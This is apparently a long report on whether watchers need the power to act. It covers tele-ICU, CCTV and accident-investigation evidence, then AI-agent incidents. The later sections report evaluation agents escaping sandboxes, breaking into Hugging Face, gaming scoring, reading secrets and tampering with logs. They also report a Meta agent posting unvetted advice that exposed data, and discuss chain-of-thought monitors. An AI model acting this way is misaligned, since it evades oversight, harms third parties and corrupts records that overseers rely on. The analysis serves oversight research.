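The helicopter crews ceased fire after their first salvo, when they saw brightly colored clothing, a strong clue that women were present, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. They had a close view and controlled the weapons themselves, so they could act on what they saw without persuading anyone else.

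## Field trials in which watchers could or could not act

The helicopter crews at Uruzgan had both control of the weapons and a closer view than the screeners, so their ceasefire doesn't show how much control alone contributed. Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of control and view, but they usually measure only detection. For example, air traffic controllers flagged conflicts 54 seconds earlier when they had control, but that result doesn't show how many collisions the extra time would prevent.

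Field trials measure outcomes for the people that monitoring is supposed to protect. Medical researchers have compared deaths among patients whose remote doctors could order treatment with deaths among patients whose remote doctors could only advise. In Newark, New Jersey, criminologists compared crime on streets where a camera operator could send a patrol car with crime on streets where operators had to wait in a queue for one. But hospitals and police forces usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of giving watchers the power to act.

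### Remote doctors with and without authority

In a tele-ICU, intensive care specialists (intensivists) support a hospital unit remotely, usually by video and often with access to the patients' electronic records. Some monitor patients continuously, and others only join the bedside team for a daily round. Some can order treatment, while others can only advise.

Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay*, pooled 20 studies with 477,637 patients and grouped the studies by the remote team's authority. When the remote team could make decisions, fewer patients died in intensive care than under standard care (risk ratio 0.82, 95 percent confidence interval 0.71 to 0.94). If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that means 18 fewer deaths, with a range of 6 to 29. There was no advantage when the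 remote team could only consult.

Stays in intensive care were about 0.8 days shorter than under standard care when the remote team had authority, and about 0.3 days longer when it could only consult. (The abstract prints a p-value of 0.14 for the shorter stays. The confidence interval beside it, from 1.46 to 0.10 days shorter, implies a value of about 0.02, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

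These results fit the idea that watchers need the power to act, but the comparison between authority and advice is indirect. Each group of studies compares remote care with standard care, and the two groups come from different hospitals. A hospital that lets remote doctors write orders may also trust them more, use them differently or have better equipment. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, describes tele-ICU models ranging from continuous monitoring with authority to scheduled rounds with advice only. If authority and continuous monitoring tend to occur together, either could explain the lower mortality.

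Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* but did not pool them because they were too different. None of the studies compared one kind of remote care with another. The reviewers point out that the 2021 analysis had combined results adjusted for differences between patients with unadjusted results. (Two of them, Carina Benstoem and Sandra Dohmen, had worked on that analysis.) Six of the non-randomised studies gave adjusted figures for deaths in intensive care. Three favoured remote care and three found no clear difference.

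Pscheidl and colleagues still think full authority may do more for patients than consultation. But the remote provider had full authority in only one of their 26 studies, which was about a pharmacist managing sedation.

### Sicker patients and more authority

A better comparison would keep the remote service the same and vary only its authority. *Managed Critical Care* (2023) comes closer, using records from more than 200 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Bedside doctors set the remote team's authority for each patient at one of three levels: emergencies only, emergencies and best practices, or full authority. Patients at the two higher levels had 25 percent higher odds of dying than patients at the lowest.

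*Managed Critical Care* suggests that more patients died under greater remote authority because doctors gave the remote team more authority over the sickest patients, not because the authority itself caused deaths. That is probably right, but the data don't establish it. The analysis already adjusted for a score of how ill each patient was, and scores on admission were similar at all three levels of authority. It also left out the 12,127 patients who had more than one level during their stay, so the result can't be explained by doctors raising the level when a patient got worse. If the paper's explanation is right, doctors must have noticed something when they set the level that the score missed. Their choice also depended heavily on whether they were managing the patient or only consulting, so it reflected more than the patient's condition.

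A German trial in Pscheidl and colleagues' review suggests how strong this kind of selection can be. In the telemedicine group, 9.8 percent of patients died in intensive care, compared with 4.2 percent of the others, apparently because doctors preferred to involve the remote team with sicker patients. After adjustment for hospital, age and severity of illness, the odds of death were only 28 percent higher in the telemedicine group, and the confidence interval included no difference.

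*Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* also describes remote doctors with two levels of authority. For about half the patients, the remote doctor could treat urgent conditions and start evidence-based therapies and treatments that the hospital had approved. For the rest, the remote doctor could write any order and fully managed the patient. Fewer patients died in intensive care once the service began. The study reports similar results at both levels but doesn't give separate figures.

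In both studies, even the remote teams with the least authority could act in an emergency. The studies therefore compare some authority with more, and most of the benefit could still come from emergency authority alone. For a watcher with no power to act, the most important comparison is between emergency authority and none, and the only evidence on that is indirect, from the pooled analysis.

### Advice that doctors mostly took

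Randomisation deals with the problem of sicker patients if there are enough hospitals. *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial called TELESCOPE in 30 intensive care units at Brazilian public hospitals, with 15,230 patients. According to Critical Care Reviews, half of the patients were in units that held a video round every weekday, led by a remote intensivist who went through a structured plan for each patient with the local team. The remote staff also supplied treatment protocols and met local managers each month about the unit's performance. The remote staff could only advise, and doctors at the hospital made the decisions.

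The remote staff made 151,723 recommendations, nearly five each time they discussed a patient, and the local teams accepted 74 percent of them. Even so, patients in these units spent an average of 8.1 days in intensive care, against 7.1 days in the comparison units, and 41.6 percent died in hospital, against 40.2 percent. Neither difference was statistically clear after adjustment. For deaths in intensive care, Pscheidl and colleagues calculate a risk ratio of 1.09, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.26. That interval excludes a benefit as large as the one Kalvelage and colleagues found when remote staff had authority, although Pscheidl and colleagues consider the estimate too imprecise to rely on.

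One possible reason that more than 110,000 accepted recommendations made no detectable difference is that most of them matched what the local doctors would have done anyway. A doctor who already plans to reduce a patient's sedation in the afternoon will accept a recommendation to do so. The measures of care support this explanation to some extent. Patients received tube or intravenous feeding on 88.7 percent of days in both groups, and they were lightly sedated or awake on about 36 percent of ventilator days with remote rounds and 35 percent without. Oxygen levels were within the target range more often in the units with remote rounds, but that difference was also uncertain after adjustment.

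Better care wouldn't necessarily have reduced deaths either. Dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* that an earlier trial in the Berlin area got doctors and nurses to follow good practice more often. Pscheidl and colleagues put the trial's risk ratio for death within 180 days at 1.02, with a wide interval from 0.76 to 1.36.

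TELESCOPE also involved very little watching. The remote intensivists held rounds on 68 percent of the weekdays when they could have, or roughly half of all the days that patients spent in these units, and didn't monitor anyone between rounds. If a patient deteriorated on a Friday evening, the remote doctor would not hear about it until Monday at the earliest. The trial is good evidence that daily advice of this kind doesn't do much in hospitals like these, but we can learn little from it about an adviser who sees an alarm at night and phones the ward.

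The pandemic further complicates the result, because nearly three-quarters of the patients arrived after it began. The researchers gave COVID-19 protocols to both groups, which may have made their care more alike. But ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, notes in its account of the trial that it isn't clear why strained resources would have affected one group more than the other.

Non-randomised studies still tend to give more encouraging results. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* reports that, in a Brazilian programme with similar rounds for COVID-19 patients, those whom the remote intensivist discussed on a larger share of their days were less likely to die. But a patient who died before the first round would have a share of zero. Unless the analysis accounted for this, early deaths could explain much of this pattern even if the rounds had no effect.

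In *A Multicenter Study of ICU Telemedicine Reengineering* (2014), Lilly, McLaughlin and colleagues identified four features of remote care associated with better results. Two concern speed, namely having an intensivist review the case within an hour and responding more quickly to alerts. The other two were following best practices and making timely use of performance data. The findings on speed are what one would expect if the value of watching depends on response time. However, hospitals that answer alarms quickly are probably well run in other ways too, and the study can't rule out that this explains their better results.

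A second Brazilian trial, TELESCOPE 2, was due to run in 25 units until January 2026, and had not reported results when dos Santos and colleagues published their analysis plan in October 2026. It adds nursing, physiotherapy and pharmacy to the rounds, along with a programme for managing quality and safety. Its designers suspect that the first trial relied too heavily on the intensivist. Dos Santos and colleagues mention no increase in the remote team's authority, so the trial should show whether fuller advice helps, but it won't test the effect of giving the team power to act.

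### Newark's cameras

Newark's police installed street cameras in 2007 and eventually had 146 of them. Two operators watched the live video, an average of 73 cameras each. An operator who saw a crime entered it into the police dispatch system, where it waited with calls from the public until the dispatchers had dealt with anything more urgent. This was advisory monitoring, since the operators could report a crime but couldn't send anyone to it.

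CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, classes this arrangement as ineffective. One of the two studies behind the rating found no significant change in shootings, car thefts or thefts from cars, and the other found a significant fall only in car thefts. Cameras elsewhere haven't done much better against violence. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, estimates that on average they have reduced violence by 4 percent and crime overall by 10 percent, but it has low confidence in the violence figure.

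The operators had also largely stopped reporting. Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, describe how reports fell from about 27 a week in the system's first 19 weeks to about two a week after it had grown to 146 cameras. This was partly because operators had too much to watch. Each time the police added a batch of cameras, weekly reports fell by 36 to 47 percent.

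In interviews, operators also said they routinely left incidents unreported because calls spent so long in the queue. Asked about one such incident, an operator said that "by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone". Piza and colleagues cite similar behaviour elsewhere. Operators in Oslo stopped reporting street drug deals because the police were more interested in catching traffickers. Another operator didn't report a shoplifter he was watching because he thought too few staff were on duty to respond quickly.

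Offenders may notice a slow response too. A San Francisco police inspector told researchers that people committed crimes in front of the cameras once they realised nobody was getting arrested. In interviews, most prisoners said they didn't see cameras as a serious threat and worried more about whether police would come. Those who had been caught or convicted with the help of camera footage took the cameras more seriously.

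### An operator with two patrol cars

In the summer of 2011, Piza and colleagues worked with the Newark police to test a faster response. They matched 38 areas, covered by 64 cameras, in 19 pairs with similar levels of violence, disorder and drug activity. They randomly chose one area in each pair for treatment, and the other carried on as before. An extra operator watched only the treatment areas and could radio a supervisor who was out with two patrol cars that had no other calls to answer.

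The trial ran for 11 weeks, from Wednesday to Saturday between 8 PM and midnight. (That makes 44 evenings, but a footnote says the grant paid for only 20 four-hour shifts and that the police, who had just laid off 167 officers, couldn't afford to add more. It is therefore unclear how many evenings the cars were actually out.)

The cars were unmarked, and between incidents they patrolled a zone that included the comparison areas. Extra police presence alone is therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the two groups.

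The new operators reported 74 incidents, and police acted on 64 of them. That is 86 percent, although the paper prints 56.5 percent, which must be a typing error. Of the 64 actions, 39 were arrests, and in the other 25 officers stopped people to question them or check for warrants. In the same weeks of the previous year, operators had reported only four incidents in these areas.

Piza and colleagues measured crime by calls to the police and compared the two groups after adjusting for the previous summer's calls and the size of each area. The operators' reports didn't go through the dispatch system and so couldn't inflate the figures.

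| Type of call | Trial hours | Whole days on which the trial ran | All 11 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | 48% lower* | 40% lower* | 22% lower |
| Disorder | 49% lower* | 33% lower | 41% lower* |
| Drugs | 6% lower | 27% lower | 12% lower |

(An asterisk marks a result that passed the trial's test of statistical significance.)

All nine estimates are in the right direction, but the raw counts are less impressive than the percentages. During trial hours, violent incidents fell from 40 to 25 in the treatment areas and rose from 21 to 34 in the comparison areas, so nearly half of the contrast comes from the increase in the comparison areas. Disorder rose from 40 to 45 in the treatment areas and from 22 to 48 in the comparison areas, so the 49 percent reduction reflects a smaller increase in the treatment areas.

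Some disorder may also have moved to the blocks next to the treatment areas. Calls about disorder there rose from 72 to 203 during trial hours but fell from 423 to 342 over the full 11 weeks, so the evidence is unclear.

With so few areas, the trial had about a 10 percent chance of detecting a small effect and a 70 percent chance of detecting a large one. Piza and colleagues therefore accepted a 10 percent risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5 percent. Low power is a reason for caution about even the significant results, because an estimate from a small trial usually has to be large to count as significant, and such estimates tend to be too large. The true reduction in violence was probably smaller than 48 percent.

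Drug activity made up 55 of the operators' 74 reports, yet calls about drugs showed no clear fall during the trial. Violence and disorder did fall clearly, although the operators reported them much less often. Piza and colleagues suggest that breaking up drug deals may have prevented the fights and disorder that surround them without stopping the dealers from selling. In the 11 weeks after the trial, there were no longer clear reductions in violence and disorder. Calls about drugs on the equivalent days then fell by about half compared with the other areas, but some of the drug activity seems to have moved nearby.

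The trial's main limitation as evidence about the value of the power to act is that it changed watching and response together. The treatment areas got an extra operator, who had far fewer cameras to watch, and two cars that came when the operator called. The operators were also new to the work, and Piza and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more alert than operators who had done it for years. Separating the effect of the extra operator from that of the cars would take two more groups, one with the extra operator but no cars and one with the cars but only the usual operators. The trial shows that the whole package probably reduced violence and disorder, but it can't show which part did so.

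### When slow response discourages reporting

The process figures suggest that most of the increase in police action came from operators reporting more, and a smaller part from police following up a larger share of the reports. In the year before the trial, operators across the whole city made 1.5 reports a week, and police acted on 0.71 a week, or 47 percent. During the trial, the new operators made about 6.7 reports a week from a fraction of the cameras, and police acted on 86 percent. If police had acted on 86 percent of the old number of reports, there would have been about 1.3 actions a week, rather than 5.8.

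Some of those extra reports must be due to operators having fewer cameras to watch and being less tired. But the patrol cars likely contributed too, since operators had said in interviews that they kept quiet because the police were slow. The model of a late stop treats noticing a failure and responding to it as separate, but in Newark slow responses seem to have led operators to report fewer incidents.

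Signal detection theory would predict this even for a fully alert operator, because a correct report is worth very little if the suspects will have left before the police arrive, but takes just as much effort to make. An operator who reports only the most serious incidents is then behaving sensibly, and neither rest breaks nor a sharper picture would change her behaviour.

An incident she doesn't report also leaves no entry in the dispatch records. The camera may have recorded it, but nobody knows to look. A police commander who saw two reports a week might conclude that the streets were quiet or that the operators were lazy, and either way would have no reason to send more cars. A slow response can therefore also destroy much of the value of watching as a record, which ought not to depend on speed.

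The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from operators' own accounts, and people who have stopped reporting crimes have an obvious reason to blame the queue. The mechanism also doesn't affect everyone. The screeners in Florida kept sending messages to the Predator crew after the crew had dismissed their assessment, but only over a few hours, whereas Newark's operators faced the same queue on every shift. A police force could test the idea cheaply by responding faster to its existing operators, changing nothing else, and counting their reports.

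### Patients, offenders and AI agents

Patients in intensive care have doctors and nurses at the bedside who will treat them whether or not anyone is watching remotely, so giving remote staff the authority to act helps only as far as they improve on that care. Many AI agents run with nobody beside them. The power to stop one could therefore be worth more than the hospital studies suggest, and advice could be worth less, because there may be nobody there to take it. An AI agent might also behave differently if it had signs that someone was monitoring it, whereas an illness doesn't change because a doctor is watching.

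Offenders react to being watched, as was intended in Newark, because they fear arrest and hear about the arrests of others. A new run of an AI agent usually has no information about what happened to the last one unless a developer has retrained it or given it a record to read. The fall in violence in Newark is therefore poor evidence that responding quickly to one agent's misbehaviour would deter the next.

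Speed is another difference. A patrol car that arrives within a few minutes may catch a drug dealer, but a response that took as long would have come too late to stop the coding agent that deleted 48,000 files.

The reluctance to report should carry over to AI monitoring better than the effects on mortality or crime, because it depends almost entirely on the person watching. If an employee has to pass an automated monitor's flags to engineers who reply the next morning, after the agent has finished its work, she is in much the same position as the operator in Newark who expected the suspects to be long gone.

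## Investigations of incidents that someone was watching, or could have watched

Accident investigators try to reconstruct what a watcher saw and what she did in the next few minutes, which field trials seldom show because they average over many patients or streets. A good investigation establishes when the first sign of trouble appeared, who noticed it, what they tried, what stopped the damage and how bad the damage was by then.

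### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs flooded the market with orders that no customer had placed, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a single server.

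The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician copied new code to only seven of its eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted how much had been filled and never retested the remaining code. When new orders set the old code running, it kept trading after those orders had been filled.

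The first sign came at 8:01 AM, when an internal system began emailing staff about an error that named the old code. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the open, senior staff saw on a risk-monitoring screen that a huge position was building. Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the program went on sending orders. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set the old code running on those servers too. The orders stopped after about 45 minutes and 4 million trades.

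Anyone who had understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to prevent the loss, but the people who noticed at 9:30 didn't have that time. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The screen was little help. According to the SEC, it showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so connecting the limit to a block on orders would have stopped the program almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so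 it knew how to build one.

Someone at Knight could disconnect the program, since the orders did eventually stop, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Hesitation is understandable, because disconnecting would probably have held up real customers' orders. But the loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even an expensive false alarm would have cost far less. The attempted repair was worse than hesitation because it increased the damage. The model of a late stop doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that an intervention either works or does nothing.

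Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed only that system and did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls, so its order focuses on missing controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no court tested them. The order is firm evidence about the emails and the screen but less reliable about why people acted as they did.

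### The safety driver in Tempe

Knight's staff were watching but had no stop ready. In Tempe, Arizona, a test driver had a brake pedal and wasn't watching the road.

At 9:58 PM on 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator in the driver's seat could take over by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a button.

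*Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's account of how the crash sequence began, and *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, describes how it ended.

| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but the software never classified her correctly as a pedestrian |
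| 1.5 seconds | The software planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identified an imminent collision, with the car moving at 40 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | The car alerted the operator and began to slow gently, and she grabbed the wheel |

The software kept relabeling Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and each change reset its prediction of her path. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever the computer drove. To keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before it responded to an emergency, and that delay used up most of the remaining time.

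Nobody can respond usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash, so the operator's only real chance was to see Herzberg without the system's help. At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 metres to stop, so she has to notice the hazard roughly 2.8 seconds before she would reach it. The sensors detected Herzberg about twice that long before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

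Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB found that she had been driving for only about 19 minutes and that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, so a slow loss of vigilance is a poor explanation. She behaved more like the MIT volunteers who ignored their simulated drones for almost half the session.

### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

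In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had only limited control over it can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

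The aftermath in Tempe seems to fit her pattern. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The NTSB put the operator's inattention first, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, along with weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

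The idea fits the operator's control less well, because she had a working brake and, by the NTSB's estimate, probably enough time to use it. Elish's defenders could reply that control also requires attention, and that Uber had made attention hard to sustain. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune, and the group running the tests had no standalone safety division. The reply has some force, since in experiments people check too little on average when automation usually works. That is a reason to redesign the job, but it doesn't show that this operator couldn't have looked up.

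The term "moral crumple zone" describes the legal outcome better than it describes the crash. The term would fit the case better if Herzberg had been visible for only one second and prosecutors had still charged the operator.

Uber could also have caught the problem before anyone died. A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely reviewed such footage. If Uber had watched a sample from earlier trips, a form of record-only monitoring, it might well have seen how often the operators who were supposed to monitor the car looked away.

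The record of the crash did prove useful. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, that is enough time for a gentle stop. But this is the company's estimate for a scene its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

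### Mars Polar Lander

Investigators in Tempe had sensor data and video, but NASA had neither when it lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft stopped transmitting shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again.

No one on Earth could have saved the lander. Its descent would have taken about five minutes, and a radio signal needed roughly 14 minutes to travel one way, so by the time a controller saw a problem, the spacecraft would already have landed or crashed. NASA had designed the lander to send no data during the descent, which saved money and weight. That decision was sensible if the only purpose of monitoring was to protect the current mission.

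Leaving out the transmitter made the lander's failure very hard to explain. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in March 2000 that the most probable cause was a false signal. When the lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could make their sensors register a touchdown. The software stored that signal and, at about 40 metres, would have used it to shut off the engines. The board inferred this from ground tests and could not confirm it. Several other failures remained plausible, including a damaged heat shield and a landing on ground too rough to survive. The board thought that omitting the transmitter was defensible for the project but not for the wider Mars programme, which had more landings to come.

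Later missions transmitted during descent. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed three weeks apart in January 2004, sent simple radio tones to mark each stage. After studying Spirit's descent, engineers set Opportunity's parachute to open higher. Phoenix, whose lander came from the same family as Mars Polar Lander, sent data to orbiting spacecraft throughout its successful descent in 2008.

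Europe's Schiaparelli lander was transmitting data when it crashed on Mars in 2016. The data showed that a motion sensor had reached the top of its range, and that the computer then calculated that the lander was below ground. The computer released the parachute early and fired the thrusters for only a few seconds. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably failed in a similar way, with software behaving as though the craft had landed while it was still in the air. The European Space Agency could identify the sequence of events from measurements, whereas NASA had to choose the likeliest of several explanations.

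Descent data could not have saved either lander, but engineers could use the data from Schiaparelli to improve the next lander. If NASA had planned a single landing, the project's decision to save the weight would have been much easier to defend.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, investigators faced an enormous record, most of which nobody had been reading.

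OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and was relying on isolated virtual computers to contain them. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

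The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives dates for what its staff saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the evaluations and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the run was not required |
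| 4 to 5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | Responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice; Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

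OpenAI did not connect its own alert to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face was the victim, and it also provided the effective stop. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, a security company's analysis, explains that Hugging Face's individual alerts looked like noise until its systems combined them into one pattern. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. A person reading each action separately would have had trouble keeping up, let alone seeing how they fitted together. (Many of the agents' runs had also ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues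 couldn't establish, so Hugging Face's action wasn't the only thing that limited the damage.)

OpenAI's first sign of trouble came more than six weeks before the break-in if one counts the late-May sighting, or two weeks before if one counts the June alert. Slowness was hardly the problem in either case, because on 27 June responders saw a real warning, identified its source and had the power to stop the run, but decided that it could continue. They had also learned about the message board, yet OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage in July. The importance of the information was lost somewhere between the two groups, as happened with the screeners' assessment at Uruzgan.

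The events of July make it doubtful that stopping the run in June would have prevented everything. Responders interrupted the agents on 5 July and closed the route the agents had found, but within about two days of the service's return, agents had found another route to the internet. Like Knight's engineers, the responders made a repair without understanding the whole fault, although their repair did no harm. A pause in June would have needed to last until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

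On 19 July, responders made the first stop five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read hundreds of stored secrets and gained control of one of its computing clusters. The earlier of these two events came two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a stop within an hour or two would have prevented both.

OpenAI has since set a shorter limit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty about an alert should now stop a run, rather than let it continue as it did in June.

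### What the logs held

The agents' logs included their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Many agents wrote plainly that their actions were outside their task. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read such reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have come in time to prevent it.

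There are two reasons to discount that claim. First, OpenAI improved its monitoring for the retrospective review using what it had learned from the incident, and a monitor that catches a known event may miss the next one. Second, an alert does not stop anything by itself. The June alert also reached a person in good time.

Reading the logs afterwards was hard even for specialists. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, which had arrived at about nine a minute, and around 1,300 very long transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents made mistakes that took time to catch. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

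The record was also open to tampering in a way that a spacecraft's telemetry isn't. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the alterations they saw were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These reports are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. For anyone who plans to rely on reading transcripts later, tampering matters more than the small number of altered entries suggests, because successful tampering would be the hardest kind to find.

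Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The scope it agreed with Wijk and colleagues excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident, and it could redact non-public information from their report. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI also limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the late-May sighting and the alert of 19 July. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted a neutral investigator with the NTSB's access and independence. The comparison is fair, because the NTSB could examine Uber's staffing and supervision as well as the car, and those turned out to be a large part of the explanation.

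### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, Meta confirmed a smaller incident that began when an engineer asked a question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question. Techzine reports that the agent posted its answer directly to the forum instead of showing the colleague a draft. The answer was wrong, and the engineer followed it. This let engineers without the right permissions see large amounts of company and user data.

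The exposure lasted about two hours, or slightly longer according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated it "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. Meta hasn't published a timeline showing who noticed the exposure or when, so the length of the response is unknown. If the incorrect answer was the first visible sign, the response took longer than two hours.

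Accounts differ on how the agent became involved. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes a routine query to an internal agent and doesn't mention a colleague in between. The Information, which first reported the story, includes the colleague.

In either version, the agent's advice was visible and a person had to act on it. People often propose human approval as a safeguard for agents, and here an engineer in effect approved the agent's plan by following it. The engineer was entirely free not to act but apparently couldn't tell that the advice was bad. A stop button would not have helped, because the agent had finished before the harm began. The useful controls were those on the data, such as an automatic block on giving so many people access at once.

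Particle.news' *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident* summarises reports that an internal review had found other contributing problems. According to those reports, a source saw no sign that anyone had misused the data, which may have been luck. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. Without the access logs, outsiders can't tell whether the response was quick enough to prevent harm or nobody happened to look at the data.

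### The incidents nobody investigates

All these cases came to public attention because something went wrong. If an organisation's watchers stop 95 of every 100 failures in time, investigators will write reports on the other five, and every report will describe watching that failed. If the watchers stop only five, there will be 95 such reports. To tell good watchers from bad ones, a reader of the reports also needs to know how many failures there were in total.

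Hindsight similarly distorts how we judge individual warnings. Knight's 97 emails look like an obvious missed opportunity to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30, but whether staff should have been reading such messages depends on how many arrived on ordinary mornings and meant nothing. Likewise, the advice OpenAI's responders gave about the 27 June alert was a reasonable judgement that turned out badly if they had correctly closed hundreds of similar alerts that year, but a serious mistake if such alerts were rare.

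Investigations are better at showing that a safeguard could have worked than at showing which one to choose. A second technician, someone to read the emails, or an automatic limit could each have prevented most of Knight's loss. The SEC had no reason to compare the costs of these safeguards, or to count the profitable trades that a badly set limit would have blocked.

Aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others about mistakes and near misses, including many in which somebody noticed in time. Reporting is voluntary, so researchers can't tell from the number of reports how often such events occur, but they can study successful interventions. AI companies have no equivalent on that scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies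 log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones. If the logs also counted false alarms and runs that staff stopped before any damage, outsiders could estimate how often monitoring works.

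## Studies of AI agents under oversight

Without company logs, experimenters can still measure how well people oversee agents, because they plant the failures themselves and know how many there are.

### A coding agent that was sometimes wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks in Python. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

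The agent's changes went straight into the file, but participants were free to edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on only when the checks passed and they were satisfied. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

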